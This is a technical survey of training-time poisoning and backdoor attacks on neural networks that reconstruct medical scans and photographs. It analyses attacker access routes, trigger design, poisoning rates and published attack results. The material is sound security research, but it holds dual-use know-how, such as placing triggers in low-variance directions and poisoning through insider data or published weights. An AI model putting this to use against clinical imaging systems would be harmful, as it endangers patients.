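# Training-time poisoning and backdoor attacks on learned image reconstruction networks

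## How reconstruction networks are trained, and where an attacker can interfere

A learned reconstruction network is a neural network that turns incomplete, noisy or low-resolution measurements into an image. Medical scanning is a prominent use. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) machines record radio signals, computed tomography (CT) machines record X-ray intensities, and software computes the image from those records. A network trained on many thousands of knee or chest scans can produce a usable image from fewer or noisier measurements than older algorithms need, so an MRI scan can be shorter and a CT scan can use less radiation.

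The dependence on training examples is also a weakness. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change what the trained network does. A poisoned network may produce worse images for every patient, or it may contain a backdoor, behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. Most research on these attacks concerns classifiers, which output a label such as "pneumonia". Far less concerns networks that output an image, and judging that research takes some knowledge of what such networks compute and who has access to the process.

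### From measurements to an image

Reconstruction is an inverse problem, usually written

y = A(x) + noise

where x is the image, y the measurements, and A the forward operator, a mathematical model of the scanner. Going from image to measurements is easy because the physics is known. Going back is hard whenever y holds too little information to settle what x was.

An MRI scanner samples the spatial frequencies of the image, known as k-space, line by line. An inverse Fourier transform of the full set of lines gives the image, but collecting them all is slow, and an examination can take more than 30 minutes. Skipping lines shortens the scan, and Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues (2018) released *fastMRI*, a public dataset for reconstructing images from the lines that remain. Their test scans keep about one line in four or one in eight, always including a narrow band of the lowest frequencies (8%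 of all lines in the fourfold case, 4% in the eightfold case). For these scans, A is a Fourier transform followed by a mask that deletes the skipped lines. Infinitely many images are consistent with the remaining data. Setting the skipped lines to zero and applying the inverse transform gives a "zero-filled" image with aliasing, in which parts of the anatomy fold over one another. Modern scanners also record with several receiver coils at once (15 in the fastMRI knee scans), and A then includes a sensitivity map for each coil.

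In CT, the forward operator is the Radon transform, which adds up the body's X-ray absorption along each straight beam. *The LoDoPaB-CT Dataset* (Leuschner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated low-dose chest scans with 1,000 beam angles, 513 parallel beams per angle and an average of 4,096 photons per detector pixel before the beam enters the body. Noise is a bigger problem here than missing data. In the paper's model, water has an absorption coefficient of 20 per metre, so absorption along a beam through 20 cm of water adds up to 4, and about 75 photons (4,096 × e⁻⁴) reach the detector pixel. This count varies randomly by roughly 9 photons, or 12%. Filtered back-projection, the standard direct formula for inverting the Radon transform, turns these variations into streaks across the image.

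### Training on pairs

Developers train a reconstruction network on pairs. Each pair contains a set of measurements and the target image the network should produce from it. In fastMRI, both parts of a pair come from one fully sampled scan. The complete k-space yields the target, and a program deletes lines from the same k-space to make the input. In LoDoPaB, the targets are finished CT images from LIDC/IDRI, a public archive of lung scans, and the measurements are simulated from those images. The fastMRI knee training set has 34,742 image slices from 973 scans, and LoDoPaB has 35,820 training pairs from 632 patients.

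How training pairs are made affects what an attacker can do. When a program generates both the input and the target from a source scan, an attacker who alters the scan beforehand changes both, and they still match. An attacker who supplies finished pairs can change only the input or only the target. A backdoor normally needs such a mismatch, where the input contains a trigger and the target does not follow from the scan.

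The usual training objective is the mean squared error over the pairs:

L(θ) = average of ‖R(yᵢ; θ) − xᵢ‖²

The network R has adjustable weights θ, and training changes θ in small steps that lower the average squared error over the training pairs. Where several images fit the same measurements, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which is one reason such networks tend to produce smooth pictures. The objective does not test whether a target is true. A false pair changes the weights just as any other pair does, and changes them more while the network's output is still far from the false target, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error.

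Suppose an attacker gives false targets to 1% of the pairs, and the inputs of those pairs look like all the others. The network does best by averaging the targets, so its output moves about 1% of the way towards the false target, and few people would notice. If the altered inputs carry a recognisable trigger, the network can learn two separate answers, one for each kind of input. This is the basic reason a small poisoning rate (the share of pairs that the attacker has altered) can be enough for a backdoor even when it would barely change ordinary output. The arithmetic assumes a network flexible enough to tell the two kinds of input apart, and it applies exactly only to squared error. Some widely used networks minimise something else, such as the baseline network released with fastMRI, which minimises absolute error.

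### PSNR and SSIM

Two scores dominate the reporting of results. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(max² / MSE)

If an image's brightness runs from 0 to 1 and its reconstruction has a mean squared error of 0.001, the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(1/0.001) = 30 decibels (dB), and the typical pixel is off by √0.001, about 3% of the range. Raising the PSNR by 10 dB cuts the squared error to a tenth, and raising it by 3 dB cuts it to about half. Decibel figures from different papers are not directly comparable because the definition of "max" in the PSNR formula varies. Zbontar and colleagues use the largest value in the whole scan volume, while Leuschner and colleagues use the difference between the brightest and darkest pixels of the single image.

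The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images through a small sliding window, often 7 × 7 pixels. For each window it computes

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightnesses of the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that keep the division stable. The score for the image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

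Both scores average over the picture, so a small but serious change has little effect on them. For example, a 320 × 320 reconstruction might be perfect except for one 10 × 10 patch, possibly a lesion, that is wrong by half the brightness range. Its mean squared error is 0.25 × 100/102,400, or about 0.00024, and its PSNR is 36 dB. Many unpoisoned networks score lower on ordinary scans.

### Clean-up networks and unrolled networks

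In the simplest design, a conventional algorithm turns the measurements into an image, and a network then improves that image. The network's input is the zero-filled image in MRI and the filtered back-projection in CT. The network is often a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages, enlarges it again and passes detail between stages of equal size. Leuschner and colleagues trained one with a squared-error loss and raised the average PSNR on unseen patients from 24.43 to 34.24 dB, and SSIM from 0.426 to 0.820. This design does not check the network's output against the measurements.

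An unrolled network builds the forward operator into its own structure. It starts from a crude image and repeats two operations for a fixed number of rounds. A data-consistency step checks what measurements the current image would have produced and moves the image so as to reduce the disagreement with y. A learned step then removes whatever looks like an artefact. In the form given by Vo and Tachella (2026), in *Efficient Unrolled Networks for Large-Scale 3D Inverse Problems*, one round is

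xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ − η · Aᵀ(Axₖ − y))

where D is the learned network, η a step size and Aᵀ the operation that carries an error in the measurements back into image space. Developers train all the rounds together, on the same pairs that a clean-up network would use. There are variants. MoDL, which *SMUG* (2023) describes in detail, puts the learned denoiser first and then solves a least-squares problem that balances agreement with y against closeness to the denoised image.

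Unrolling improves accuracy. Using the same type of network in both designs, Vo and Tachella measured 35.02 dB for clean-up and 37.74 dB for unrolling on three-dimensional brain MRI at fivefold acceleration, so the squared error with unrolling was a little over half that with clean-up. *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues, 2020) describes E2E-VarNet, an unrolled MRI network with 12 rounds and about 30 million weights, trained to maximise SSIM. On fastMRI brain scans at fourfold acceleration, it reached 41 dB, compared with 38 dB for a U-Net.

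Data consistency ties the image to the patient's own measurements, but too loosely to guarantee protection against poisoning. In E2E-VarNet, the correction acts only on the k-space lines that the scanner recorded. At fourfold acceleration, about three quarters of the lines are missing, and only the learned part fills them in. In Vo and Tachella's formula, the learned step also comes last, so no correction follows it. Training data shapes the learned step in both designs. Whether a separate comparison with the measurements could expose a tampered output is a question about defences that the architecture alone does not settle.

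### Evasion, degradation and backdoors

An evasion attack alters the input of a trained network without interfering with its training. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) made pretrained fastMRI networks add a short white line that was not in the scan, using changes to k-space that were invisible in the zero-filled image. In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) found that a U-Net and a reduced E2E-VarNet were about equally sensitive to such changes on fastMRI knee scans, despite the VarNet's data-consistency steps.

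These results show that the networks are fragile, but not that anyone can poison them, because the attacker in each case searched for a harmful input to a network whose weights were already fixed. A poisoner acts earlier, has to change the weights through training, and may never see the resulting network.

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, sort poisoning attacks by whether the attacker needs further access after training. Poisoning that degrades every output, for example, needs no further access, but routine testing on clean data can reveal the damage. A backdoor needs a trigger in the input at the time of use, but it can pass routine testing because a successful one leaves clean performance (quality on inputs without the trigger) almost unchanged. The backdoor target, the effect of the trigger, may be a whole substitute image, a local change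 or a loss of quality. The attacker can set the trigger and target by hand or choose the poison by bi-level optimisation, in which an outer search takes the victim's training into account.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts direct tampering with a model's weights in a separate category from poisoning. The distinction makes little practical difference to a hospital that downloads a finished network, because the network behaves the same whether the backdoor came from bad data or from edited weights.

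### Four kinds of access

What an attacker can achieve depends on their position in the training process. The table lists four positions, though one person may hold more than one.

| Access | What the attacker can change | What must still happen for a backdoor to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | Some training pairs: the measurements, the targets or both. The loss, the network design and other people's pairs stay out of reach. | The developer must train on the altered pairs, and the network must pick up the link between trigger and target. Later, an input must carry the trigger. |
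| Controlling training, or publishing a trained model | Everything: all the pairs, the loss, the design and the final weights. | Someone must use the model without retraining it so far that the backdoor disappears. An input must carry the trigger. |
| Taking part in federated training | The attacker's own pairs and the weight updates sent to the central server. Other sites' data stay out of reach. | The backdoor must survive averaging with the other sites' updates. An input at some site must carry the trigger. |
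| Altering measurements at the scanner | The measurements of current scans, and also future training data if the hospital keeps those scans for training. | The network must already contain a backdoor from one of the other routes. This access then supplies the trigger. |

A backdoor attack requires the trigger to appear in an input, which is easy to overlook because researchers add the trigger themselves in experiments. In a hospital, a person who slipped altered pairs into a dataset two years earlier has no access to today's scan. They would need an accomplice near the scanner or a trigger that occurs naturally, such as an ordinary feature of certain scans. An attacker who knows the network and can alter measurements at the scanner might find evasion simpler than a backdoor.

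A trigger added at the scanner also has to survive preprocessing to reach the network intact. According to the *MRI acquisition and reconstruction cookbook*, a typical pipeline removes correlated noise between coils, rescales the k-space data, corrects it for timing errors and compresses the coil channels before reconstruction. Developers apply the same steps when they make training pairs. A study that adds the trigger directly to the network's input image skips these steps, so its success rate applies to an attacker who can modify that input, not to one who only has access to the scanner.

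### Where practice offers an opening

**Public data.** Before fastMRI, the public collections of raw knee k-space held 100 scans or fewer. The fastMRI release has 8,344 volumes of raw data, and others have followed. *MosaicMRI* (2026), a raw dataset of muscles and joints, cites public sets for the heart, breast and prostate and for low-field scanners. An outsider could not simply have uploaded a scan to fastMRI, since the data came from clinical scanners under a hospital-approved study. Staff checked the images by eye for faces and patient details, but not for manipulation.

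More people handle derived datasets. LIDC/IDRI drew on seven academic centres and eight companies. The LoDoPaB team then cropped and rescaled its images, simulated measurements from them and published the result on the open repository Zenodo. The first version of their paper stated that neighbouring slices were at least 7.5 mm apart. They corrected this after finding that the slice files were not in the order they had assumed. The accidental error did little harm, but it reached publication in a carefully documented dataset, and an attacker would have designed a change to be harder to see.

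Insiders have an easier path than outsiders. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) model an attacker with an ordinary job, such as a radiology technician or data analyst, who can add samples through normal work but has no access to the training code. They conclude from earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough for an attack, whatever the size of the dataset. Those studies cover language models, diagnostic image networks and decision-making agents, so the figure should be tested before it is applied to reconstruction networks.

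An attacker can also interfere by publishing tampered weights, since downloading pretrained networks is already common, at least in research. The fastMRI code repository offers trained weights for both the U-Net and E2E-VarNet, and Buğday and colleagues ran their experiments on such pretrained models. The hardware needed for training is a strong incentive to download. Morshuis and colleagues, who had to retrain, reported that E2E-VarNet at its original batch size needs 32 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each. They cut the network from 12 rounds to 8 and halved its channels to fit it on their machines. A group without that hardware will use the published weights, including anything the publisher has built into them.

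In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own scans and sends only weight updates to a server, which averages them and returns the result. Hospitals train this way mainly because of privacy law. *Advancing MRI Reconstruction* adds that joint training exposes a reconstruction network to more kinds of scanner. A malicious participant has full control of its local data and updates, as Goldblum and colleagues point out, but these are only a small share of the total. Encrypting individual updates so that the server cannot read them is a common privacy measure, but it also prevents the server from checking them for tampering.

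For reconstruction, this is still mostly a future risk. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) reviewed 68 studies covering 11 types of cancer. The two MRI reconstruction methods in its brain-cancer table relied largely on public datasets, including fastMRI, and the reconstruction studies listed in *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) are much the same. *Real-world federated learning in radiology* describes most federated learning research as simulation.

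The closest security test is on a related task. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) trained a U-Net across four centres to turn brain MRI into synthetic CT images, and had one centre blend random noise into its MRI and CT volumes. At high noise levels, the shared model became useless under ordinary averaging. This shows that one participant in four can wreck a shared image-producing network, but the attack was crude and had no trigger, so it remains unclear whether one participant can plant a backdoor.

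*From Offline to Inline Without Pain* reports that moving raw data out of a scanner for outside reconstruction has generally been manual work. It presents a way to run custom reconstructions within the normal workflow through the open-source platform Gadgetron. The scanner sends raw k-space data to outside software and receives images back. This is useful to researchers, but someone with access to the connected computer could also alter measurements without touching the scanner.

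None of these works documents a real case of a poisoned reconstruction network. Abtahi and colleagues label their eight health-care scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". People have manipulated other learning systems through their data, and Goldblum and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay and commercial spam filters as examples. The lack of a documented medical case is weak reassurance, because Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning in health care would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months and observe that clinical validation rarely requires a test for it.

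## Why planting a backdoor in a reconstruction network differs from planting one in a classifier

A backdoor in a classifier only has to change one decision. If a chest X-ray classifier gives "pneumonia" a probability of 40% and the trigger raises it to 60%, the label flips and the attack has fully succeeded. A reconstruction network outputs a whole image. If the trigger moves every pixel of a knee scan 60% of the way to the backdoor target, the result is a blend of the real knee and the false one. A reconstruction backdoor can therefore partly succeed, and how well it works depends on how training handles the conflict between clean and poisoned examples.

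### Training on conflicting targets

Squared-error training averages conflicting targets, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose an input y occurs in training with several different targets x, whose average is x̄. If the network outputs r, its average squared error on that input is

average of ‖r − x‖² = ‖r − x̄‖² + the spread of the targets around x̄

The network cannot change the second term, so its best output is x̄, the conditional mean. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a finite training set. The ideal output is a sum of the training images, each weighted by the probability that it produced the measurements.

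Now let an attacker poison a share p of the pairs by adding a trigger to the input and replacing the target with a fixed image b. For any input y, let w be the probability that it came from a poisoned pair. The best output becomes

R(y) = (1 − w) · x_clean + w · b

where x_clean is the output of an unpoisoned network for the same input. Bayes' rule gives the weight:

w = p·f₁(y) / (p·f₁(y) + (1 − p)·f₀(y))

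Here f₁ and f₀ describe how often y occurs among triggered and clean inputs. The attacker needs w close to 1 when the trigger is present and close to 0 otherwise. A classifier trained on the same mixture estimates the same kind of probability but then rounds it to a label.

A network that minimises absolute error, like the fastMRI baseline, is trained towards the median of the possible values for each pixel instead of their average. If a pixel has only two possible values, one clean and one chosen by the attacker, the median switches from the clean value to the attacker's when w, the probability of the attacker's value, passes one half. The network's output then changes abruptly, much as a classifier's does. With many plausible clean images, the median shifts more gradually as w increases.

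Real networks follow the averaging formula fairly closely, at least on clean data. Nguyen and colleagues trained three types of network on 10,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels and compared their outputs with a version of the formula restricted to small image patches. Median agreement was generally 25 dB or better. They repeated the test with a small network on fourfold-undersampled fastMRI knee slices, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, and found agreement of about 32 to 33 dB on training slices and 29 to 30 dB on new ones. These figures measure how well the formula predicts the network's output, not image quality. The formula was least accurate on inputs that were rare in training. Triggered inputs are rare when the poisoning rate is low, so the formula's predictions are less trustworthy for a backdoor than for ordinary scans.

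### A worked example with one scene

The weight w is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Every scan shows the same known scene, and the measurements differ only by Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Poisoned inputs also contain a fixed trigger t. Let d = ‖t‖/σ, the size of the trigger in the measurements divided by the noise level. For the average triggered input, the log-odds that it is poisoned are

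ln(w/(1 − w)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + d²/2

The first term is the network's prior, and the second is the evidence from the trigger. The second term changes sign for the average clean input.

| Trigger size d | w on a triggered input, p = 10% | w on a triggered input, p = 1% | w on a clean input, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.001 |
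| 4 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.00004 |

A trigger with d = 1 is nearly useless because it moves the output only 15% of the way to the target and also contaminates clean scans by 6%. At d = 4, the triggered output almost exactly matches the target, and clean scans show no visible change. The poisoning rate matters much less than the size of the trigger because the rate enters through a logarithm, while the size enters as a square. Reaching w = 0.5 requires a d of about 2.1 at a 10% poisoning rate, 3.0 at 1% and 3.7 at 0.1%.

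Results also vary between scans, since noise can hide or mimic part of the trigger. The log-odds have a standard deviation of d, so at d = 2 and p = 10% about two thirds of triggered scans have a w between 0.10 and 0.86. One patient's image might look nearly normal while another's looks mostly false. The attack success rate therefore depends heavily on where the researcher sets the threshold.

This illustration cannot predict the outcome of a real attack. It assumes unlimited training data and a network flexible enough to learn any function. Real networks tend to learn smooth functions, as Nguyen and colleagues note, which blurs a sharp switch between two outputs. The biggest omission is variation in anatomy. Real scans differ far more than noise alone would make them, and a trigger has to stand out against all of that variation. If anatomy varied three times as much as the noise along the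 direction of the trigger, a trigger with d = 4 would have an effective d of only 4/√(1 + 9), or about 1.3, and w at a 10% poisoning rate would fall to about 0.2.

### Trigger size, direction and poisoning rate

That last point is close to the central result of *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024). They analyse an attack on a two-class classifier in which the attacker, who controls only the data, shifts a random share p of the inputs by a fixed trigger and relabels them all as one class. They call the attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as an unpoisoned model's error on clean inputs.

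The proof rests on three main assumptions. Inputs must become rarer with distance from the centre of their class, as they do in a Gaussian distribution. The loss function must change smoothly enough. For the results on large training sets, the poisoned mixture must also be about as easy to learn as clean data. For a loss such as squared error, and a trigger that is long enough compared with the gap between the classes, the bounds are

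error on clean inputs ≤ (E + C·h) / (1 − p)

error on triggered inputs ≤ (E + C·h) / p

E is the model's ordinary error on the poisoned mixture, and C is a constant. h is the chance that an ordinary input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class centre, measured along the trigger's direction. It is smaller when the trigger is longer or when ordinary inputs vary little in that direction. The poisoning rate p affects the two bounds differently. At p = 1%, the multiplier is 1.01 in the clean bound and 100 in the triggered bound.

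For Gaussian data, Wang and colleagues prove that the best direction for the trigger is the one in which the data vary least. The trigger's squared length must then grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples, because a larger training set makes the unpoisoned model more accurate and so raises the standard for success. If the data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any size along it succeeds.

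Their experiments are consistent with this. With a small square in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs and a 5% poisoning rate, the share of triggered images classified as the attacker's label rose from 51% to 99% as the square's pixel value went from 1 to 30 on a scale of 255. On handwritten digits, raising the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 1% increased this share from 41% to 92%, while clean accuracy stayed at 98% or above. The theory does not settle whether an attack can succeed when the poisoned share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

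Wang and colleagues extend the zero-variance result to models with complex outputs, which are closer to reconstruction networks. They tested it on an image generator that takes a class label as input, using an extra label as the trigger, and on a translation model, using an inserted word. Neither model's input resembles a noisy scan. Scanner noise varies in every direction, so a trigger that passes through a scanner never meets the zero-variance condition. A trigger added directly to the network's input image might meet it. For example, if every scan skips the same k-space lines, clean zero-filled images contain nothing at those frequencies, so a pattern made of them would stand out at any strength.

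The advice that bigger triggers are better can fail when the training and test triggers differ in strength. Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and testing. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fix the strength of the test trigger and vary only the training trigger. They study linear classifiers on data from two Gaussian classes, with about as many dimensions as examples and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes. They too find that low-variance directions are the most damaging, and they prove it for squared loss. But attack success rises with the strength of the training trigger only up to a point, then falls. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to fit that the model becomes only slightly sensitive to the trigger, so a weaker test trigger has little effect. ResNet-18, a deeper network,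 showed the same peak on two classes of CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate.

The one-scene example has a similar peak. For a given trigger strength at the time of use, the best training trigger has the same strength. If the network learned a trigger of size d but receives it at half strength, the evidence term is zero and w equals p, however large d was. This matters for reconstruction because a scanner and its preprocessing may weaken a trigger that the training files contained at full strength.

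### How imaging weakens triggers and targets

Undersampling removes part of the trigger before the network receives it. Suppose a trigger of size d = 4 spreads its energy evenly over k-space, and fourfold undersampling keeps a quarter of that energy during both training and use. Energy is proportional to the square of size, so d falls to 2. At a 10% poisoning rate, w then drops from 0.997 to about 0.45, and the output changes from a nearly perfect substitution to a ghost image. FastMRI's masks always keep the lowest frequencies, so a trigger confined to them would lose nothing. However, those frequencies also hold most of the variation between patients, which makes a trigger there harder to distinguish from natural variation.

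In the formula of Nguyen and colleagues, a fixed operation, such as an approximate inverse of the forward operator, often comes before the network. This operation can remove more of the trigger, and only the part that remains affects the weights.

Data consistency restricts the target more than the trigger. If a network's last step puts the measured k-space lines back into the image, only the skipped lines can contain false content. The measured centre of k-space fixes the overall brightness and broad shapes, so replacing a knee with an unrelated picture would fail. A small bright spot could mostly survive, because its energy is spread almost evenly over k-space and, at fourfold acceleration, about three quarters of it falls on skipped lines. The last step also puts the trigger back into the image, which might reveal the attack.

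How much freedom the attacker has depends on the scan. Wang, McDonagh and Davies (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Learning Methods for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, point out that image content in the null space of the forward operator, which produces no measurements, automatically passes a consistency check. With one coil and sixfold acceleration, the null space contains five sixths of the image's dimensions. Using several coils shrinks it, because each records the anatomy with a different sensitivity. The attacker's freedom also depends on the network's design, and is greater with networks such as E2E-VarNet, which adjust the image towards the measurements without replacing any values.

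A trigger cannot affect distant pixels if the network has a limited receptive field, which is the region of the input that can influence a given output pixel. In the fastMRI test by Nguyen and colleagues, this region was 11 × 11 pixels, so a mark in the corner could affect only output pixels within five pixels of it. Their networks also treated every position alike, so they could not produce a fixed picture at a fixed location unless something in the input marked that location. Classifiers rarely have this problem because they combine information from the whole image into one answer.

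In practice the limit is looser. Nguyen and colleagues had to modify standard designs to make them strictly local, and each output pixel of an ordinary U-Net depends on a much larger area of the input. Undersampling in MRI also spreads a small mark across the zero-filled image through aliasing, and unrolled networks mix information from the whole image in every data-consistency step.

Augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of each pair, can dilute a trigger. Flips and quarter turns create eight versions of an image, so a trigger that started in one corner appears in several places and orientations. In the one-scene formula, splitting the poisoned examples among eight versions lowers the log-odds by at most ln 8, or about 2.1. At p = 10% and d = 4, w would still be 0.98. Added noise weakens the backdoor more, since doubling the noise level halves d, which has the same effect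 as the fourfold undersampling above. Random cropping sometimes removes the trigger but leaves the false target, and such pairs harm clean performance without strengthening the backdoor.

### When the input supplies its own target

An attacker can't easily supply a false target when the training program makes the target from the input. The clearest case is learned image compression, where an encoder network turns a photograph into a short code and a decoder turns the code back into a photograph. Training rewards a short code and an output that matches the input. If someone adds a trigger to a training photograph, the target contains the trigger too, so the network learns to compress photographs that contain it.

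*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) concludes for this reason that poisoning the data would be hard, and instead assumes an attacker who starts with a trained compression model. The attacker retrains only the model's encoder on public photographs, while training a second network to generate a faint trigger for each image, and then passes the altered encoder to the victim. The attack therefore belongs with those that tamper with published models, and its results do not show what someone who merely supplies training images could do.

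With that access, Yu and colleagues put four backdoors into one model and tested the first two on the 24 photographs of the Kodak set. Without a trigger, output quality fell only slightly, from 31.08 to 30.85 dB. One trigger cut it to 5.0 dB, which leaves little of the picture. Another kept the quality but increased the size of the code roughly 35-fold, from about 0.26 to 9.05 bits per pixel. The other two made a separate program that labels street scenes mistake cars for road and vegetation for buildings, succeeding on 78% and 95% of the relevant pixels in city photographs.

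The follow-up paper, *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), shows how much a trigger's form matters for a network that outputs images. Yu, Wang and colleagues trained backdoors with several kinds of trigger under the same loss and settings. In one compression model, a faint overlay of a cartoon cat left the output at 33.0 dB, so the attack practically failed. Their own learned trigger was slightly fainter but brought the output down to 5.6 dB. This agrees with the theory that a trigger's size alone does not decide whether the attack succeeds, although the theory assumes an attacker who does not control training, and here the attacker did.

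They also tried altering the decoder and leaving the encoder clean, which weakened the attack. The share of car pixels mislabelled as road fell from 95% to 61%, and the output in the quality attack rose from 6.2 to 8.5 dB. They suggest that the clean encoder weakens the trigger before it reaches the altered decoder. A scanner's forward operator could have a similar effect, since it too sits between the trigger and the network and the attacker cannot retrain it. In the 2023 experiments, a slight blur raised the output for triggered images from 3.5 to 20.8 dB and lowered it for clean images by about 2 dB, but tripling the trigger's strength restored the attack.

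Compression raises a question about MRI networks that train without separate target images. The vast majority of methods train on pairs of undersampled and fully sampled data, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Magnetic Resonance Image Reconstruction* (2025). But full sampling is sometimes impractical, for example when imaging a beating heart. Wang, McDonagh and Davies compare 21 self-supervised methods that learn from undersampled measurements alone.

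The simplest of these methods passes the network's output through the forward operator and compares the result with the measurements. As in compression, the network must reproduce any trigger in the measurements, and the attacker has no separate target to falsify. But this method provides no information about the skipped lines, so it is of little use by itself. More capable methods, such as SSDU, randomly split each scan's measurements into two parts. The network reconstructs an image from the first part, and the loss compares that image with the second.

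Splitting gives an attacker an opportunity that compression does not, because the network has to predict measurements missing from its input, whereas in compression the input already contains the whole answer. The network predicts them using patterns it has seen across many scans. If the poisoned scans contain both a trigger and the same false detail, a network could learn to predict the detail wherever the trigger appears. In a later scan with the trigger and healthy anatomy, it might add the detail to the lines the scanner skipped. The same reasoning applies to fastMRI-style pairs, whose two halves come from a single scan.

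Self-supervised training would still make the attack harder. The attacker could not pair an input with an arbitrary image and would have to forge entire scans, and a later patient's real measurements would contradict part of the forgery. Yu and colleagues' experiments do not test any of this, because their attacker bypassed the training data. Making targets from measurements seems to narrow the choice of backdoors, but that is no reason to assume that self-supervised MRI networks are immune.

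## Heuristic poisoning with fixed triggers and replaced targets

In heuristic poisoning, the attacker chooses the trigger and the target by hand, without optimisation. The attacker takes some training pairs, adds the same trigger to each input, replaces each target with the desired false output, and puts the pairs back. The victim then trains as usual. The attacker only needs to be able to supply training data.

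Poisoning with a fixed trigger and a replaced target comes from work on classifiers, in particular an attack called BadNets. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses it almost unchanged, placing a 3 × 3 white square in the corner of 5, 10 or 20% of the training images and relabeling them all as class 0. When the network outputs images, the attacker replaces the target image instead of a label. Published results disagree on whether this works. *When Does Backdoor Attack Succeed in Image Reconstruction?* (2022) reported that heuristic backdoors performed poorly on reconstruction networks, while a 2025 study of super-resolution reported that most of them succeed.

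### The usual triggers

That later study, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BadRefSR*, took six fixed triggers from the classifier literature:

- Patch: a small white square in the lower right corner, as in BadNets.
- Blend: a faint overlay of another picture, here a cartoon at 5% strength.
- Colour shift: the same change of colour at every pixel.
- Filter: a photo-app effect that alters the picture smoothly, without sharp edges.
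- Warp: a slight, smooth bending of the picture.
- Reflection: a second scene laid over the picture as if mirrored in glass.

The patch puts a strong signal into a few pixels, while the other five triggers spread a weaker signal over the whole image. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) and *BadSR* (2025) use fixed triggers as baselines for their own optimised triggers.

### BadRefSR: the same poison in two networks

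Super-resolution enlarges a small photograph and fills in the missing detail. In the reference-based kind, the network also receives a sharp photograph of similar content and copies fine texture from it. Yang, Chen and colleagues put the trigger in this reference photograph and left the small one untouched, reasoning that users look at the output but seldom at the reference. The trigger therefore never passes through the forward operator, which makes the attack easier than one with a trigger in a scanner's measurements.

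Their attacker is a data provider who publishes a poisoned dataset and knows nothing about the victim's network. The training set, CUFED, has 11,871 pairs of everyday photographs. In the main test, the attacker poisons 20% of the pairs (about 2,374) and gives them all the same target, a photograph containing letters, buildings and plants. The victims are two networks that enlarge images fourfold, MASA-SR (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2021) and TTSR, from *Learning Texture Transformer Network for Image Super-Resolution* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020). Training minimises absolute error plus a "perceptual" loss, which compares features that a pretrained classifier extracts from the network's output and the target.

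The paper states that the attacker does not need to control training, but its loss function leaves some doubt about this. The total loss is the loss on clean pairs plus the loss on poisoned pairs. If each term is a sum over its own pairs, ordinary training on the mixed dataset minimizes the same loss. If each term is an average, the poisoned fifth of the data counts as much as the rest, and only someone who controls training could arrange that weighting.

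The table gives the PSNR in decibels on CUFED5, a test set of 126 photographs. The clean columns compare the output with the true photograph. The triggered columns compare it with the false target, so a high number there means the attack worked.

| Trigger | MASA-SR, clean | MASA-SR, triggered | TTSR, clean | TTSR, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 25.85 | – | 25.65 | – |
| Patch | 24.69 | 22.40 | 23.91 | 13.35 |
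| Blend | 24.74 | 27.76 | 23.09 | 13.35 |
| Filter | 25.02 | 30.76 | 23.71 | 13.06 |
| Colour shift | 23.28 | 9.35 | 23.96 | 13.00 |
| Warp | 24.81 | 29.96 | 23.77 | 14.80 |
| Reflection | 24.54 | 28.20 | 23.87 | 16.30 |

The filter is the most effective trigger on MASA-SR. Its triggered outputs differ from the false target by about 3% of the brightness range at a typical pixel, with an SSIM of 0.955. Blend, warp and reflection also come close, the patch is noticeably worse, and the colour shift fails.

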